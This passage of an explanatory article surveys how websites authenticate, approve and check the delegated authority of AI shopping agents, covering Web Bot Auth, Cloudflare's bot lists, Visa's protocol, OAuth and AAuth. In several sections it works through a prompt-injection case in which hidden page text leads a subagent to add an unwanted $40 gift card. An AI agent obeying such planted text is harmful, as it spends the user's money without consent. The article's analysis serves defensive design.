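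The June draft also says that a signing key must not be tied to a specific person. A key should stand for a role, a company or a piece of automation, such as "news-aggregator-bot", because sites could use a personal key to track its owner across the web. The September version keeps the reason but drops the outright ban. The example with Alice fits poorly with either version, because her agent's address is agent.alice.example. Someone who runs OpenClaw at home and publishes a key on a personal domain could also be tracked, because every site that checked the signature would see the same address. But when a company runs the agent, as in Ana's case, one key may serve all its customers, and the shop then cannot tell her from the others by the signature. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that does not tie a request to a specific sender.

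### What a valid signature proves

When the shop's check succeeds, the shop knows that someone with a private key signed the covered parts of the request, that operator.example's directory listed the matching public key when the shop last fetched it, and that the request arrived before the signature expired. A site that doesn't check nonces can't tell whether it has received the same request before.

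The name in this statement is a web address, and a fraudster can register one that looks like a well-known company's. An operator with a bad record can also abandon its address and register another. Meunier and Major designed the protocol for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, so they do not try to prevent either. They also allow operators to publish keys at an ordinary page address instead of the directory's fixed location. The shop can then attribute the request to that page but not to the domain's owner, which matters on platforms where many customers have pages under one domain.

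A signature also doesn't show that an AI model chose the action. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too. A site that offers a service only to AI agents would need some other test.

An operator can also add claims to the request and sign them, such as a header stating that it wants the page in order to answer a user's question and not to train a model. Chowdhury notes that the signature proves who made the claim and that nobody altered it, but not that the claim is true. The signed claim is still useful because, if the operator's later conduct contradicts it, the site has a record of what the operator said and can withdraw the operator's privileges.

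A second test case shows a limit of authentication. Suppose a product page contains hidden text telling visiting agents to add a $40 gift card to the basket. This is prompt injection, which means putting text where an agent will read it, to change what the agent does. Ana's subagent obeys and submits the order, and the operator's software signs the request. The shop finds the right key, an intact request, a current time and a new nonce. It correctly marks the request as verified, because the request did come from Ana's operator.

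Better storage or a faster refresh of the directory would have reduced the harm from the stolen key, but neither would help here, because the proper party signed the order. The mistake happened before the signing, when the subagent took its instructions from the page. An honest misunderstanding about whether $120 included delivery would produce an equally valid signature. The signature does give the shop and Ana's bank good evidence of which operator's system sent the order, and so whom to ask. To find out whether Ana wanted the gift card, they need a record of what she authorised, which Web Bot Auth does not carry.

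### The working group and its timetable

The charter on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page limits the group to sites meant mainly for people. It covers search crawlers, web archivers, link checkers, crawlers for AI training, and AI agents that act for users. It excludes user authentication, interfaces built for software, a vocabulary for bots' intentions, the tracking or assigning of reputation, and detection of bots that don't sign their requests. The draft's limits therefore come in large part from the charter, and a later version is unlikely to identify Ana or rate her operator unless the IETF changes it.

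The group's schedule was tight. The IETF's *WG Review* (2025) notice, which invited comments on the charter until 12 October 2025, listed April 2026 as the date for sending two sets of specifications to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves IETF standards. One set was to define the authentication method, and the other a way to convey more information about a bot. Guidance on running the system, including its effects on the openness of the web, was due in August 2026.

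The work started slowly. At the November 2025 meeting, several participants asked the group to define the problem and its use cases first, and the chairs skipped the detailed proposals. Kevin O'Connor expected the overall effect on the web to be negative. Nottingham's draft of the use cases is dated April 2026, when the first specifications were due. By July the group was discussing mechanisms again, and the IETF (2026) agenda gave 40 minutes each to the signature draft and the anonymous alternative.

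On 1 September 2026 the group adopted the signature draft, five months after the milestone for sending a finished one to the steering group. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text. When adopted, the draft had not gone to the steering group and had no shepherd, the person who guides a document through approval. The Meunier and Major draft also moved from the "informational" category to the one for proposed standards. For the second specification, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) had proposed a "Signature Agent Card", a file in which an operator describes its bot's identity, purpose and expected request rate. Rijo reported in November 2026 that a new coalition, whose members remain unnamed, was taking agent identity to the IETF.

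The text is still changing, so what a product or paper must do depends on which version it follows. The June version allowed operators to leave out the Signature-Agent header and had no rule that sites store keys together with their addresses. The September version requires both the header and storing keys with their addresses. Some software still sends an even older form of the header, which sites may accept but new signers must not use. The September draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it first.

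## Approval: who decides which agents are trusted

Approval is a third party's decision to list an authenticated agent as trusted. It depends on authentication, because a list of trusted agents is useless if anyone can pretend to be on it. But when the shop verifies a signature from operator.example, it learns only which web address published the key. If the shop has never heard of the operator, it still has to decide whether to serve the request.

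It is easier for the shop to use someone else's list of trusted agents than to look into every unfamiliar operator itself. Cloudflare keeps a list of bots for websites in general, and Visa keeps one of shopping agents.

### Cloudflare's verified bots

The policy in Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires a bot to identify itself honestly and not abuse the access it gets. The operator can identify the bot by signing requests with Web Bot Auth, by publishing a list of IP addresses and keeping a stable user-agent string, or by using reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name registered for an address. A bot can therefore be verified without signing its requests. To satisfy the rule against abuse, the bot must obey robots.txt, send requests at a reasonable rate, and have no record of attacking sites or evading their owners' preferences.

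Operators apply through a form in their Cloudflare account, where they state what the bot does, how it uses what it reads, and who runs it, according to Laxman in *BotBase for Operators*. Until August 2026, Cloudflare's staff checked each application by hand against an internal rubric, and applicants had to email support to learn whether anyone had looked at theirs. Yearly submissions had grown about sevenfold since 2023, so Cloudflare automated the first stage. Its software now checks whether the bot duplicates one already listed, whether its user-agent string is distinctive, and whether the claimed proof of identity works. A bot that passes can enter the directory immediately, while staff review doubtful cases. Rejected applicants see the reason and can apply again.

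These automated checks mostly concern the bot's identity. A new bot has little behaviour to examine, so the second condition matters more after listing, when Cloudflare can watch the bot's traffic across many sites. Cloudflare removes a bot if, for example, its traffic doesn't match its declared purpose, an attacker takes over its IP addresses, or the operator leaves security flaws unpatched. If an organisation breaks the rules repeatedly, or follows them with one bot and breaks them with another, Cloudflare may revoke the status of all that organisation's bots. More than 20 percent of web domains use Cloudflare, and Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, call losing trusted status across those domains "a deterrent with teeth."

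Agents like Ana's don't fit well into this system because many people direct them. In August 2025 Cloudflare created a separate category for them, called signed agents. According to Lee, an agent then qualified if users generally directed it, its infrastructure signed its requests with Web Bot Auth, and it followed Cloudflare's policy. The first four were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own remote browser was also classed as a signed agent. But a security scanner that Cloudflare runs on that browser could be a verified bot, because only Cloudflare directs it and it has its own signature.

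On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare merged signed agents into the verified list and replaced the old distinction with two labels. "Direct" means that only the operator can send requests as the bot, and "Intermediary" means that many users can. Ana's operator would be an intermediary. The shop can see from this label that, even if it trusts the operator, it may have no reason to trust each of the operator's customers.

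### What a listing changes for the shop

Until July 2026, Cloudflare let verified bots in by default. Now a verified bot gets in only if the site allows its category. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default. Every customer, including those on the free plan, can set separate rules for search crawlers, agents and crawlers that collect training data. Customers on the most expensive plan can also write rules for a single bot, or use the *cf.bot_management.signed_agent* field to treat all signed intermediaries as a group.

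Lee and Becker also announced new defaults for domains joining Cloudflare from 15 September 2026. Search crawlers would still get in, but agents and training crawlers would be blocked from pages with ads, on the assumption that the owners of those pages want people to see the ads. If Ana's shop joins under these defaults, runs ads on its product pages and doesn't change the settings, it will block her subagent even though the subagent is on the list. A listing lets a shop admit an agent by category, but the shop has to choose to do so.

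### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. The protocol uses Web Bot Auth's signatures but changes where shops find the keys. In plain Web Bot Auth, each operator publishes its own keys. For the Trusted Agent Protocol, Visa hosts a directory of the agents registered with it, as Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce*. A shop can therefore learn from one lookup both who signed a request and whether Visa accepts the signer. Mastercard also hosts a directory of registered agents for its own scheme, Agent Pay.

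Agents get into the directory through a programme called Visa Intelligent Commerce. Rubail Birwadker, a Visa executive, said in VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* that approved agents meet Visa's "standards for trust and reliability". He didn't give the criteria or say whether Visa charges for approval, and Visa declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting takes. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* says checking the signature ensures that a request "comes from a trustworthy source." The signature can show that the request came from an agent in Visa's directory, but the claim that the agent is trustworthy depends on Visa's vetting, which was largely hidden from shops when the protocol launched.

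The shop can leave the checking to its content delivery network. Lohe and Allen list seven checks that Cloudflare performs, most of them the same as in Web Bot Auth. The main differences are that the key must come from the card network's directory, every signature must include a nonce, and the tag must be agent-browser-auth for browsing or agent-payer-auth for paying. An experimental Cloudflare guide for merchants recommends accepting the browsing tag on product pages, only the paying tag at checkout, and neither on account pages. Under those rules, if someone captured the signature that Ana's subagent used to look at a shoe, the checkout would refuse it.

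The specifications and examples are not yet consistent. Lohe and Allen's sample request has Web Bot Auth's general tag, so it would fail their own check. It also stays valid for an hour, while the merchant guide allows eight minutes.

A full purchase message has three signed parts:

| Part | What it contains | What the shop can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent signature | The site, the page, the times, the nonce, the key's identifier and the tag | Recognise a listed agent and see whether it says it is browsing or paying |
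| Consumer recognition | Details that Ana has agreed to share, such as an email address or loyalty number | Find her existing account or fill in its forms |
| Payment information | A reference to a card the shop already holds, or a payment token | Take the payment |

The second and third parts each have their own signature, made with the same key as the first, according to the documentation of the Legal Context Protocol, a separate project intended to attach its own data to Visa's messages. Without these signatures, someone who handled the message in transit could replace Ana's details with another customer's.

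Using one key for all three parts limits what they prove. The consumer recognition part is the operator's statement that its agent is acting for Ana, and Ana has signed nothing in it. The introduction to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) says merchants can verify that an agent "has the user's permission to act," but the operator's signatures alone cannot show that. The evidence has to come from the steps in which Ana approves a payment, which belong to the topic of consent.

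### Registries that anyone can publish

The draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier that proposes the Signature Agent Card also proposes registries, which are published lists of agents in a standard format that any site's software can load. A card is only the operator's claim about itself, so a registry's publisher approves an agent by deciding to include it.

PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that Cloudflare offers its own list of trusted bots in this format, so that sites on other companies' servers can use it. Other organisations can publish competing or specialised lists. For instance, a library association could list web archives, and a site could accept everything on both that list and Cloudflare's.

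The working group's charter rules out tracking or assigning reputation, so the publisher of each registry, rather than the IETF, decides which agents to list. The format makes it easy to start a registry, but it also makes it easy for sites outside Cloudflare's network to adopt Cloudflare's choices, and an agent gains little from a registry that few sites load.

### The gatekeeping objection

*The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), published in June 2026 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, is the best-known case against these systems. Noble supports the working group's aim of protecting sites from bots that overload them, but she objects to giving sites a reliable way to identify each bot. She argues that sites could use it to block competitors, dissidents or anyone who hasn't paid. She warns that this would give site owners a veto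 over investigative journalism, web archives, price-comparison services and accessibility tools for disabled people.

Her argument and similar ones from other critics have three premises:

1. Once sites can check signatures, they will turn away automated visitors that don't sign or aren't on a list.
2. A few companies will keep the lists that most sites use.
3. Newcomers, archives and researchers will fail to get onto the lists, or be unable to pay, and will lose access.

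Critics inside the IETF had raised the same fear earlier. In slides for the November 2025 IETF meeting, they predicted that sites would block their "opponents", citing pairs such as Walmart and Amazon, or governments and watchdogs. They compared the result to an internet without net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike, and warned that privileged bots would get "a superhighway".

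In his draft on use cases, Nottingham finds little dispute over slowing down bots that send too many requests, which he notes a site can do without knowing who runs them. He also finds broad agreement that sites should be able to check how bots behave. Participants disagree about whether sites should be able to admit or refuse bots because of who they are. Some see finer control as a fair response to the flood of AI traffic, while others think it interferes with people's freedom to read the web through the tools they choose. Some also value bots as a check on powerful sites, though Nottingham adds that some bots are more powerful than the sites they visit.

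He records a related dispute over sites that show bots different content than they show people. A shop might hide or change its prices when it detects a bot, which would defeat the purpose of Ana's price-comparison subagent.

Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a large archive of web pages, has an interest in both sides of this argument. It depends on open access to sites, and Cloudflare's policy already names it and the Internet Archive as examples of verified archivers. Greg Lindahl, who works at Common Crawl, joined the IETF mailing list's discussion of use cases in December 2025.

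### How well the evidence supports the objection

Cloudflare's default settings are good evidence for part of the first premise, because they block bots that Cloudflare hasn't verified, and its customers make up a large share of the web. But Cloudflare also accepts proof by IP address, so the settings show that sites exclude unlisted bots, not that they exclude unsigned ones. Noble describes only what would happen if sites limited crawling to an approved list. According to the IETF minutes, Martin Thomson described a milder use of signatures at the November 2025 meeting, in which sites offer better service to bots with good reputations. The protocol doesn't determine which of these uses will prevail.

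A law could settle the matter. The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require anyone who uses automated tools to visit a website to identify themselves and explain why they are collecting information, according to *Breaking the Open Web Won't Stop the Bad Bots* (Bailey and Vartanian, 2026). More than 300 media representatives lobbied for it in September 2026. Bailey and Vartanian accept that AI crawlers harm publishers but argue that the bill would also hamper reporters. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into officials' share trading that used a crawler to gather material and analysed over 31,000 financial disclosures. Writing for the EFF, Daly and Noble (2026) also oppose the bill in *The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Doesn't Target Bad Bots*. The bill would make identification compulsory for bots, whereas Web Bot Auth leaves the choice to bot operators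 and the sites they visit.

The second premise describes the present situation well. Cloudflare decides who is on the list that its many customers use, and each card network decides which shopping agents to register. VentureBeat warns that Visa could favour large technology companies over start-ups or come under pressure to exclude controversial ones. Cloudflare also has conflicting interests, because it sells a remote browser that competes with those of two companies on its list, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, and runs a marketplace where sites charge crawlers for access. Neither fact shows that it has treated a rival unfairly. Competing registries could weaken its position, but so far they are mostly hypothetical.

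The third premise has the least direct support. Noble's statement gives no example of a researcher or archive that lost access because of signatures. Archives are losing access for other reasons, though. An analysis by the journalism site Nieman Lab, described on Techdirt's *bots* page, found more than 340 US local news sites limiting the Internet Archive's ability to save their stories. Large publishers had begun blocking the archive for fear that AI companies would take articles from its copies, even though Cloudflare lists this well-known non-profit as an example of a verified bot. Archives can therefore lose access without Web Bot Auth, and approval doesn't prevent it.

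An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* may have made it hard for new bots to get listed. It required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, but sites that blocked unlisted bots would keep a new bot from building up that traffic. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* criticised these thresholds and the removal of inactive bots. It called the programme both quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for the wider web. The current policy page no longer states a minimum.

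Defenders of Web Bot Auth have three replies:

- **Blocking by IP address already favours large companies.** As Nottingham points out, identifying bots by something other than their addresses would help those on rented servers compete with companies that own theirs. This is a strong reply to anyone who would leave things as they are. It is weaker against critics who fear that better identification will make sites block more bots than they do now, and Nottingham leaves open whether authentication would help or hinder efforts to prevent that.
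- **Anyone can publish a key.** This is true, and no company's permission is needed. But it answers a worry about authentication, and the critics are worried about approval. A start-up can make a perfect signature and still be missing from every list.
- **The charter addresses openness.** The guidance that the working group planned on this subject could discourage sites from refusing all unlisted bots, but the IETF cannot make them follow it.

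Rescorla and Barnes propose an anonymous alternative in response to the same concern. They accept that identifying each bot lets a site monitor and block the ones that misbehave, but they warn of harm to the open web. Nottingham asks whether a scheme that never ties a bot to a real company would be useful enough. It may well be for limiting the number of requests, but a site that wants to admit only particular companies would still need to know which company runs each bot.

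### A new operator with a valid key

Suppose a start-up launches a shopping agent, publishes its keys at newagent.example and signs every request correctly. An online shop can verify the signatures from the first day. If the shop checks them itself, it can admit the agent without consulting any list of trusted agents, watch how the agent behaves and build its own record of the operator.

If the shop uses Cloudflare's default settings, however, Cloudflare blocks the agent because it isn't verified. The start-up can open a Cloudflare account and apply for verification, and because the review is automated, it may not take long. Even once the agent is verified, the shop must still allow agents as a category.

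The start-up does worse at a checkout that enforces Visa's protocol. The checking software looks for the key in Visa's directory, doesn't find it and rejects the order, even though there is a copy at newagent.example. Under the merchant guide, a shop can choose to apply its ordinary bot rules to *unsigned* requests instead of rejecting them. At such a shop, the start-up's agent might do better by leaving out the signature and passing for a person's browser. Nottingham observes that sites will probably still admit bots they cannot tell from browsers. Strict lists can therefore encourage unlisted operators to hide, even though the signatures are meant to make operators identifiable.

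### A listed agent that misbehaves

Suppose Ana's operator is on Cloudflare's list, and another of the operator's customers uses the same agent to copy the shop's entire price list every hour. The signatures are valid and the listing is genuine. The shop can complain to the operator or block it, but blocking it would also stop Ana's order. Cloudflare can remove the operator from its list, but that would also affect all of the operator's customers, and at many more sites.

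Cloudflare is experimenting with a finer method, in which an intermediary adds a header identifying the party for whom it sends a request. In Lee and Becker's example, that party is a company, OpenAI. This would help a shop tell apart the companies that use the same remote browser. To distinguish Ana from the customer copying prices, the shop would need the header to include information about individual users, and would have to trust the operator to report it correctly. Lee and Becker concede that such a system may not work for people who cannot "afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

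With Visa's protocol, the outcome depends on how much weight the shop gives the listing. Lohe and Allen planned an optional rule for Cloudflare's customers that would exempt every agent registered with Visa or Mastercard from the site's other bot and firewall rules. A shop that turned it on would admit the price copier because of vetting done before the misconduct began. Visa describes a more cautious arrangement with Akamai, another content delivery company, that combines the agent's signature with live checks for unusual behaviour. Removing an agent from Visa's directory also takes time to have an effect at every shop, because the checking software keeps copies of keys it has already fetched.

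The hidden text that made Ana's subagent buy a $40 gift card is a harder case, because the operator intended no harm. Even if a card network had vetted the agent carefully, the order would still arrive with a valid signature and the correct paying tag. If the operator knew about the weakness and did not fix it, Cloudflare could treat it as an unpatched vulnerability and remove the agent from its list. Sites could then refuse the agent's next request, but this would not cancel the gift card.

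## Delegation: showing what an agent has been authorised to do

In delegation, a user gives an agent limited authority, part of which the agent may pass on to other agents. The shop cannot learn from authentication or approval whether Ana allowed the agent to buy anything. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want sites to be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

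### Impersonation

Ana could give the agent her password for the shop. Engineers call this impersonation, because the agent logs in as Ana and appears to the shop to be her. The agent can then do anything she can, including changing the delivery address, and she can't be sure of shutting it out unless she changes her password. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, reports that agents working through a browser often operate this way. Sites then tend to log the agent's actions just as they would the user's.

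Impersonation can do harm even when the agent is honest. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that logs in to a patient portal with credentials that don't mention its limits. The portal gives it the whole record, including a specialist's video that it can't process because it handles only text. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard note that it did not use all the information. If the credentials had identified the agent and its limits, the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

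Putting a limit in the instruction, as Ana did with the $120, does not solve this, because the shop never sees the instruction and hidden text may cause the agent to ignore the limit.

### How OAuth grants limited access

OAuth is a standard, nearly two decades old, that replaces the shared password with a token, a piece of data that grants limited access. As Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, points out, anyone who has let an app read their calendar without giving it their password has probably used OAuth. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft whose authors work at OpenAI, AWS, Okta and other companies, recommend the same procedure for agents:

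1. The agent sends Ana's browser to the shop's authorisation server, the computer that issues tokens, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Ana logs in there and approves the list. The agent never sees her login details.
3. The server sends the agent a short code by way of the browser.
4. The agent takes the code directly to the server, proves its own identity and receives a token.
5. The agent attaches the token to its requests, and the shop checks it each time.

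Suppose Ana approves at 10:00. The token could contain these fields:

| Field | Value | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| iss | login.shoes.example | The server that issued the token |
| sub | ana-4821 | The user |
| client_id | shopping-agent | The agent |
| aud | api.shoes.example | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | catalog:read orders:read orders:create | What the agent may do |
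| exp | 12:00 | When the token stops working |

This token lets the agent search the catalogue, look up Ana's shoe size in her past orders and place an order. The agent cannot change her address, because the token's scope does not include that permission.

The $120 limit is missing, however. A scope consists of labels that the shop defined in advance, and orders:create covers an order of any size. The shop could define a finer permission that includes an amount, or rely on a mandate, which is a separate signed record of what Ana has authorised the agent to buy.

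The shop's server, not Ana, signs the token. The token therefore shows that someone logged in as Ana and approved the list, and it is only as reliable as that login. Some servers issue tokens with no readable fields, so the shop's other systems have to query the server to find out what each one means. Anyone who handles such a token learns less from it, and the server's reply also shows whether the token is still active.

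The client_id works poorly on the open web because it identifies an agent only to the server that issued it. Hardt (2026) notes in *AAuth Protocol* that an identifier from Google is meaningless at GitHub, so an agent has to register with each new service. Shops could let agents register automatically, but South's white paper warns that this creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to a responsible company. An operator could instead use a web address as its client_id and publish a description of the agent there, much as it publishes its keys for Web Bot Auth.

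### Workload identity and AIMS

The agent needs its own credentials to prove its identity in step 4. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as a workload, the engineers' term for a running piece of software. Many companies already identify their workloads with a system called SPIFFE. A name such as spiffe://operator.example/shopping-agent refers to one program within the operator's systems. Before issuing a credential for that name, the operator's software checks facts about the program, such as where it is running. The credential soon expires, and the software renews it automatically.

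The draft forbids giving the language model any access to these credentials. The software around the model holds them and attaches them to requests. Hidden text on a page might still cause the model to make a bad purchase, but it cannot make the model leak the credentials, because the model has no access to them.

SPIFFE works best where one company controls the machines. The shop cannot inspect the operator's servers, so it has little reason to rely on the operator's internal checks. According to South's white paper, today's methods are therefore adequate for an agent that uses several tools within one company, but not for agents that work across companies.

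Kasselman and colleagues call their overall model the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. It describes the functions a deployment needs, from identifiers and credentials to monitoring and compliance, and combines existing standards instead of defining a new protocol. By September 2026, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted their draft and replaced it with a document of its own under the AIMS name. A separate draft, *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), whose authors include people at Anthropic and OpenAI, covers agents that act on their own behalf but not those that act for a user.

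### A grant that the user signs

South and colleagues would have Ana sign the grant herself. Their design extends OpenID Connect, an addition to OAuth that lets one company confirm a user's identity to another. Ana logs in to a company that offers this service, called an OpenID provider, and registers her agent there, or the operator does so automatically. The agent then has three tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies Ana, as in an ordinary login.
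- The agent ID token describes the agent. It may hold only an identifier, or also the agent's documentation and known limitations.
- The delegation token, which Ana signs, contains the agent's permissions, an expiry time and references to the other two tokens, such as their hashes.

The hashes tie the grant to one person and one agent, so nobody can attach Ana's permission to a different agent. Her signature is also better evidence than a server's record that she clicked a button. But software on her phone or computer would have to keep her key and sign for her, and an attacker who controlled that software could also sign as her.

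The same information could be carried in verifiable credentials, signed statements that the holder can show in part and without going through a central provider each time. South and colleagues think this would improve privacy, but note that OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing and cancelling tokens. They expect many systems to combine the two.

### Two proposals called AAuth

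Two independently developed proposals are both called AAuth, to the annoyance of Flanagan (2026) in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*. Hardt's is a new protocol. Every agent instance has its own key and uses it to sign every request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. Ana chooses a "person server", which identifies her to sites, manages her consent and logs her agents' requests to it. When her agent tries to place an order, the shop gives it a signed description of the access it needs. The agent takes this to the person server, which asks for Ana's consent if necessary and issues a token for that shop.

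Rosenberg and White's *AAuth* (2025) instead extends OAuth to agents that people reach by phone or text message. Such an agent cannot send the user's browser to a login page, so it collects identifying details during the conversation. A forerunner of this draft (White, 2025) proposed describing permissions in ordinary language and having the agent give a reason for its request. Rosenberg and White's draft expired in April 2026. Hardt published an eleventh revision of his draft in September, and it now contributes to work at the OpenID Foundation, though the IETF has not adopted it.

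### From Ana's agent to a subagent

Suppose Ana's main agent now hires a subagent to compare prices and place the order. The subagent needs less authority than the main agent has. The main agent can tell it Ana's size, so it has no reason to read her past orders, and half an hour should be enough. Its token could differ from the main agent's like this:

| Field | Main agent's token | Subagent's token |
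|---|---|---|
| sub | ana-4821 | ana-4821 |
| act | None | price-subagent, and within that entry shopping-agent |
| scope | catalog:read orders:read orders:create | catalog:read orders:create |
| exp | 12:00 | 10:30 |

The act field (short for "actor") shows that another party is using Ana's authority. In this example, it lists the subagent first and then the agent that delegated to it.

South's white paper describes two ways to narrow authority at each step. In one, OAuth Token Exchange, the main agent sends its token to the authorisation server and asks for a narrower one for the subagent. One server then applies the rules and can cancel tokens more easily, but every handover requires an extra exchange of messages.

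Other token formats let the main agent narrow a token without contacting the server. In one of them, called macaroons, the issuer uses a secret key to compute a code from the token's identifier. The main agent uses that code as the key for a second code, computed from the first restriction, and so on:

- code 0 = H(secret key, token identifier)
- code 1 = H(code 0, "no past orders")
- code 2 = H(code 1, "expires 10:30")

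H is a function that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The main agent passes on the restrictions and code 2 but keeps the earlier codes. The subagent can add further restrictions but cannot remove any it received, because that would require an earlier code. The shop's server has the secret key, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the result with the code it receives.

Kasselman and colleagues continue narrowing permissions inside the shop, whose website may consist of many small programs. If these programs passed the subagent's token to one another, an attacker who found it in a log file could use it to place a different order. To prevent this, the shop can exchange the subagent's token for a transaction token, which is valid only for this order and this amount.

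### Must authority always shrink?

Hardt disagrees with a strict rule that each step may receive only part of the previous step's authority. In his example, a flight-booking service asks a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the user nor her agent could have done directly. In his protocol, the person server evaluates each step against what the user wanted.

For subagents, Hardt's person server checks each request against the permission that Ana gave the main agent, so hiring a subagent does not create new authority. The disagreement is therefore limited to services that call other services to do their part of the job, for which Hardt makes an exception. A strict rule would hinder those services, but a site can check it mechanically, whereas Hardt's alternative depends on the person server's judgment.

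### Where the link gets lost

The easiest way to break the chain is for the main agent to hand its own token to the subagent. If nothing tied the token to the main agent's key, the shop would accept it but see only the main agent's name, and the subagent could read Ana's past orders. Kasselman and colleagues warn against a similar shortcut, in which a tool forwards an agent's token to another service.

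There can also be a gap in authorisation between an agent's tools and the services behind them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced by Anthropic that originally had no authentication and now uses OAuth. South's 2025 white paper observed that MCP covered the agent's access to the tool's server but not that server's access to the next company, for which developers often wrote their own arrangements. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* describes the July 2026 version as clarifying these trust relationships, which may involve several clients, tool servers, authorisation servers and outside services.

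If a different company runs the subagent, the shop also has to decide whether to accept that company's tokens. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that the agent exchange its token for a signed statement that the shop's authorisation server will accept, then use the statement to get a token from that server. This requires the two companies' servers to have established trust beforehand, which they may not have done if Ana's agent has only just found the shop. According to South's white paper, a site at the end of a delegation chain should be able to verify every link back to the user, but this is not yet possible for agents across the open web.

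Hardt's protocol deliberately hides the link between the main agent and the subagent from the shop. The main agent obtains the subagent's token for it, and the person server records which agent hired which. The tokens the shop sees identify Ana, usually by a pseudonym that differs from site to site, but they don't identify the main agent or show its link to the subagent. This protects her from tracking, but an investigator who starts from the shop's records has to ask the person server for the rest. Hardt also forbids subagents to hire their own subagents, so longer chains have to use independent agents, each with its own grant.

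Cancelling a grant is harder still. If Ana changes her mind at 10:10, the authorisation server can refuse to issue new tokens, but the subagent's token remains valid until 10:30 unless the shop learns of the change. Under Hardt's rules, tokens last at most an hour. With macaroons, the issuer may not know that the subagent has one, and South's white paper calls revocation in such systems largely unsolved. The Shared Signals Framework standard lets companies notify one another of cancelled sessions, but this helps only if the shop subscribes and acts promptly.

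Several users may also share a subagent, and the others should not lose access when one user withdraws a grant. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, VERA, that treats grants as a network. If Ana withdraws her grant, the shared agent remains available as long as another independent path of authorisation leads to it.

### Permissions for software that chooses its own steps

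The developers of a calendar app know when they write it that it will need access to a calendar. Hardt argues that agents, by contrast, discover which services they need as they work, often long after the user has left. Ana's agent might learn halfway through that the cheapest pair is at another shop or that the sale price requires a loyalty account. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*, find "fundamental mismatches" between OAuth and the ways people use agents. Granting broad permissions in advance would give Ana less protection, but with narrow ones her agent would have to keep stopping to ask for more.

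A user's instructions to an agent are less exact than a click. South's white paper gives the example of a user who forwards a complicated email thread with a short request. The agent has to work out from the request and the thread how much authority the user meant to give it.

South and colleagues respond by limiting the agent's resources more than its tasks. It is hard to list every step that "buy running shoes" might involve, but easy to list the shops and accounts the agent may use, and ordinary software can enforce that list even after an attacker has misled the model. Ana would describe the limits in plain language, a model would translate them into formal rules, and she would check the result. The weak point is the translation, where Ana would have to notice any mistake herself. The survey observes that cryptography can stop anyone from widening a permission later, but the initial choice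 of permissions may still depend on a model.

The $40 gift card from the earlier example shows what such limits can and cannot prevent. If the token capped the order at $120 and the shop enforced the cap, it would refuse an order for the gift card and a $112 pair of shoes. With a $75 pair, the total would be $115 and the order would go through. A rule that allowed only footwear would block the gift card, but someone would have had to think of it in advance.

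Another reply is to ask Ana when something unexpected comes up. An OAuth-related standard called CIBA can send a request to her phone while the agent continues with other work. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the authorisation server record her answer. They do not count a "yes" in the agent's own chat window as authorisation, and a site would have no evidence of it beyond the agent's report. They concede that CIBA fits poorly when the need for confirmation arises mid-task. South and colleagues add that people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading.

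Hardt's answer is to authorise the task itself. The agent proposes a "mission", a written description of the job with a list of approved tools, and Ana approves it. The person server then compares each request with the mission and with what the agent has already done. One blogger had objected that AAuth had no clear place for lasting authority over a task, but withdrew the objection in *aauth now has a mission layer*.

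Missions fit agents better than fixed scopes do, but somebody still has to interpret them. By default Ana supervises the requests herself, so she is again asked too many questions, although the person server can pass the job to another server. A language model could do it, but South and colleagues warn that natural language is too ambiguous to be the only safeguard. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues also starts from a mission, but doesn't specify how to translate it into permissions.

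Flanagan, who followed the discussions at the IETF's San Francisco meeting, writes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that standards groups have worked on delegation for decades, and that AI raises its unsolved problems again, faster and at larger scale. That seems right for Ana's purchase. OAuth can already carry a narrow permission to the shop, but deciding what that permission should be is harder. Hardt's person server might catch the $40 gift card, since a mission to buy running shoes does not cover one, but only if the shop's description of the requested access lists the items in the basket. If the description mentions only "an order", it will match the mission.

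## Consent to a purchase: payment tokens and signed mandates

Suppose Ana's agent is ready to pay for a pair of shoes. Ana's bank may later ask how much the agent could spend, whether Ana agreed to this order, and whether these were the shoes she wanted. The agent could stay under a $120 spending limit and still buy a pair Ana never approved. Ana could also approve an order and later regret it because the agent had misinformed her about the alternatives.

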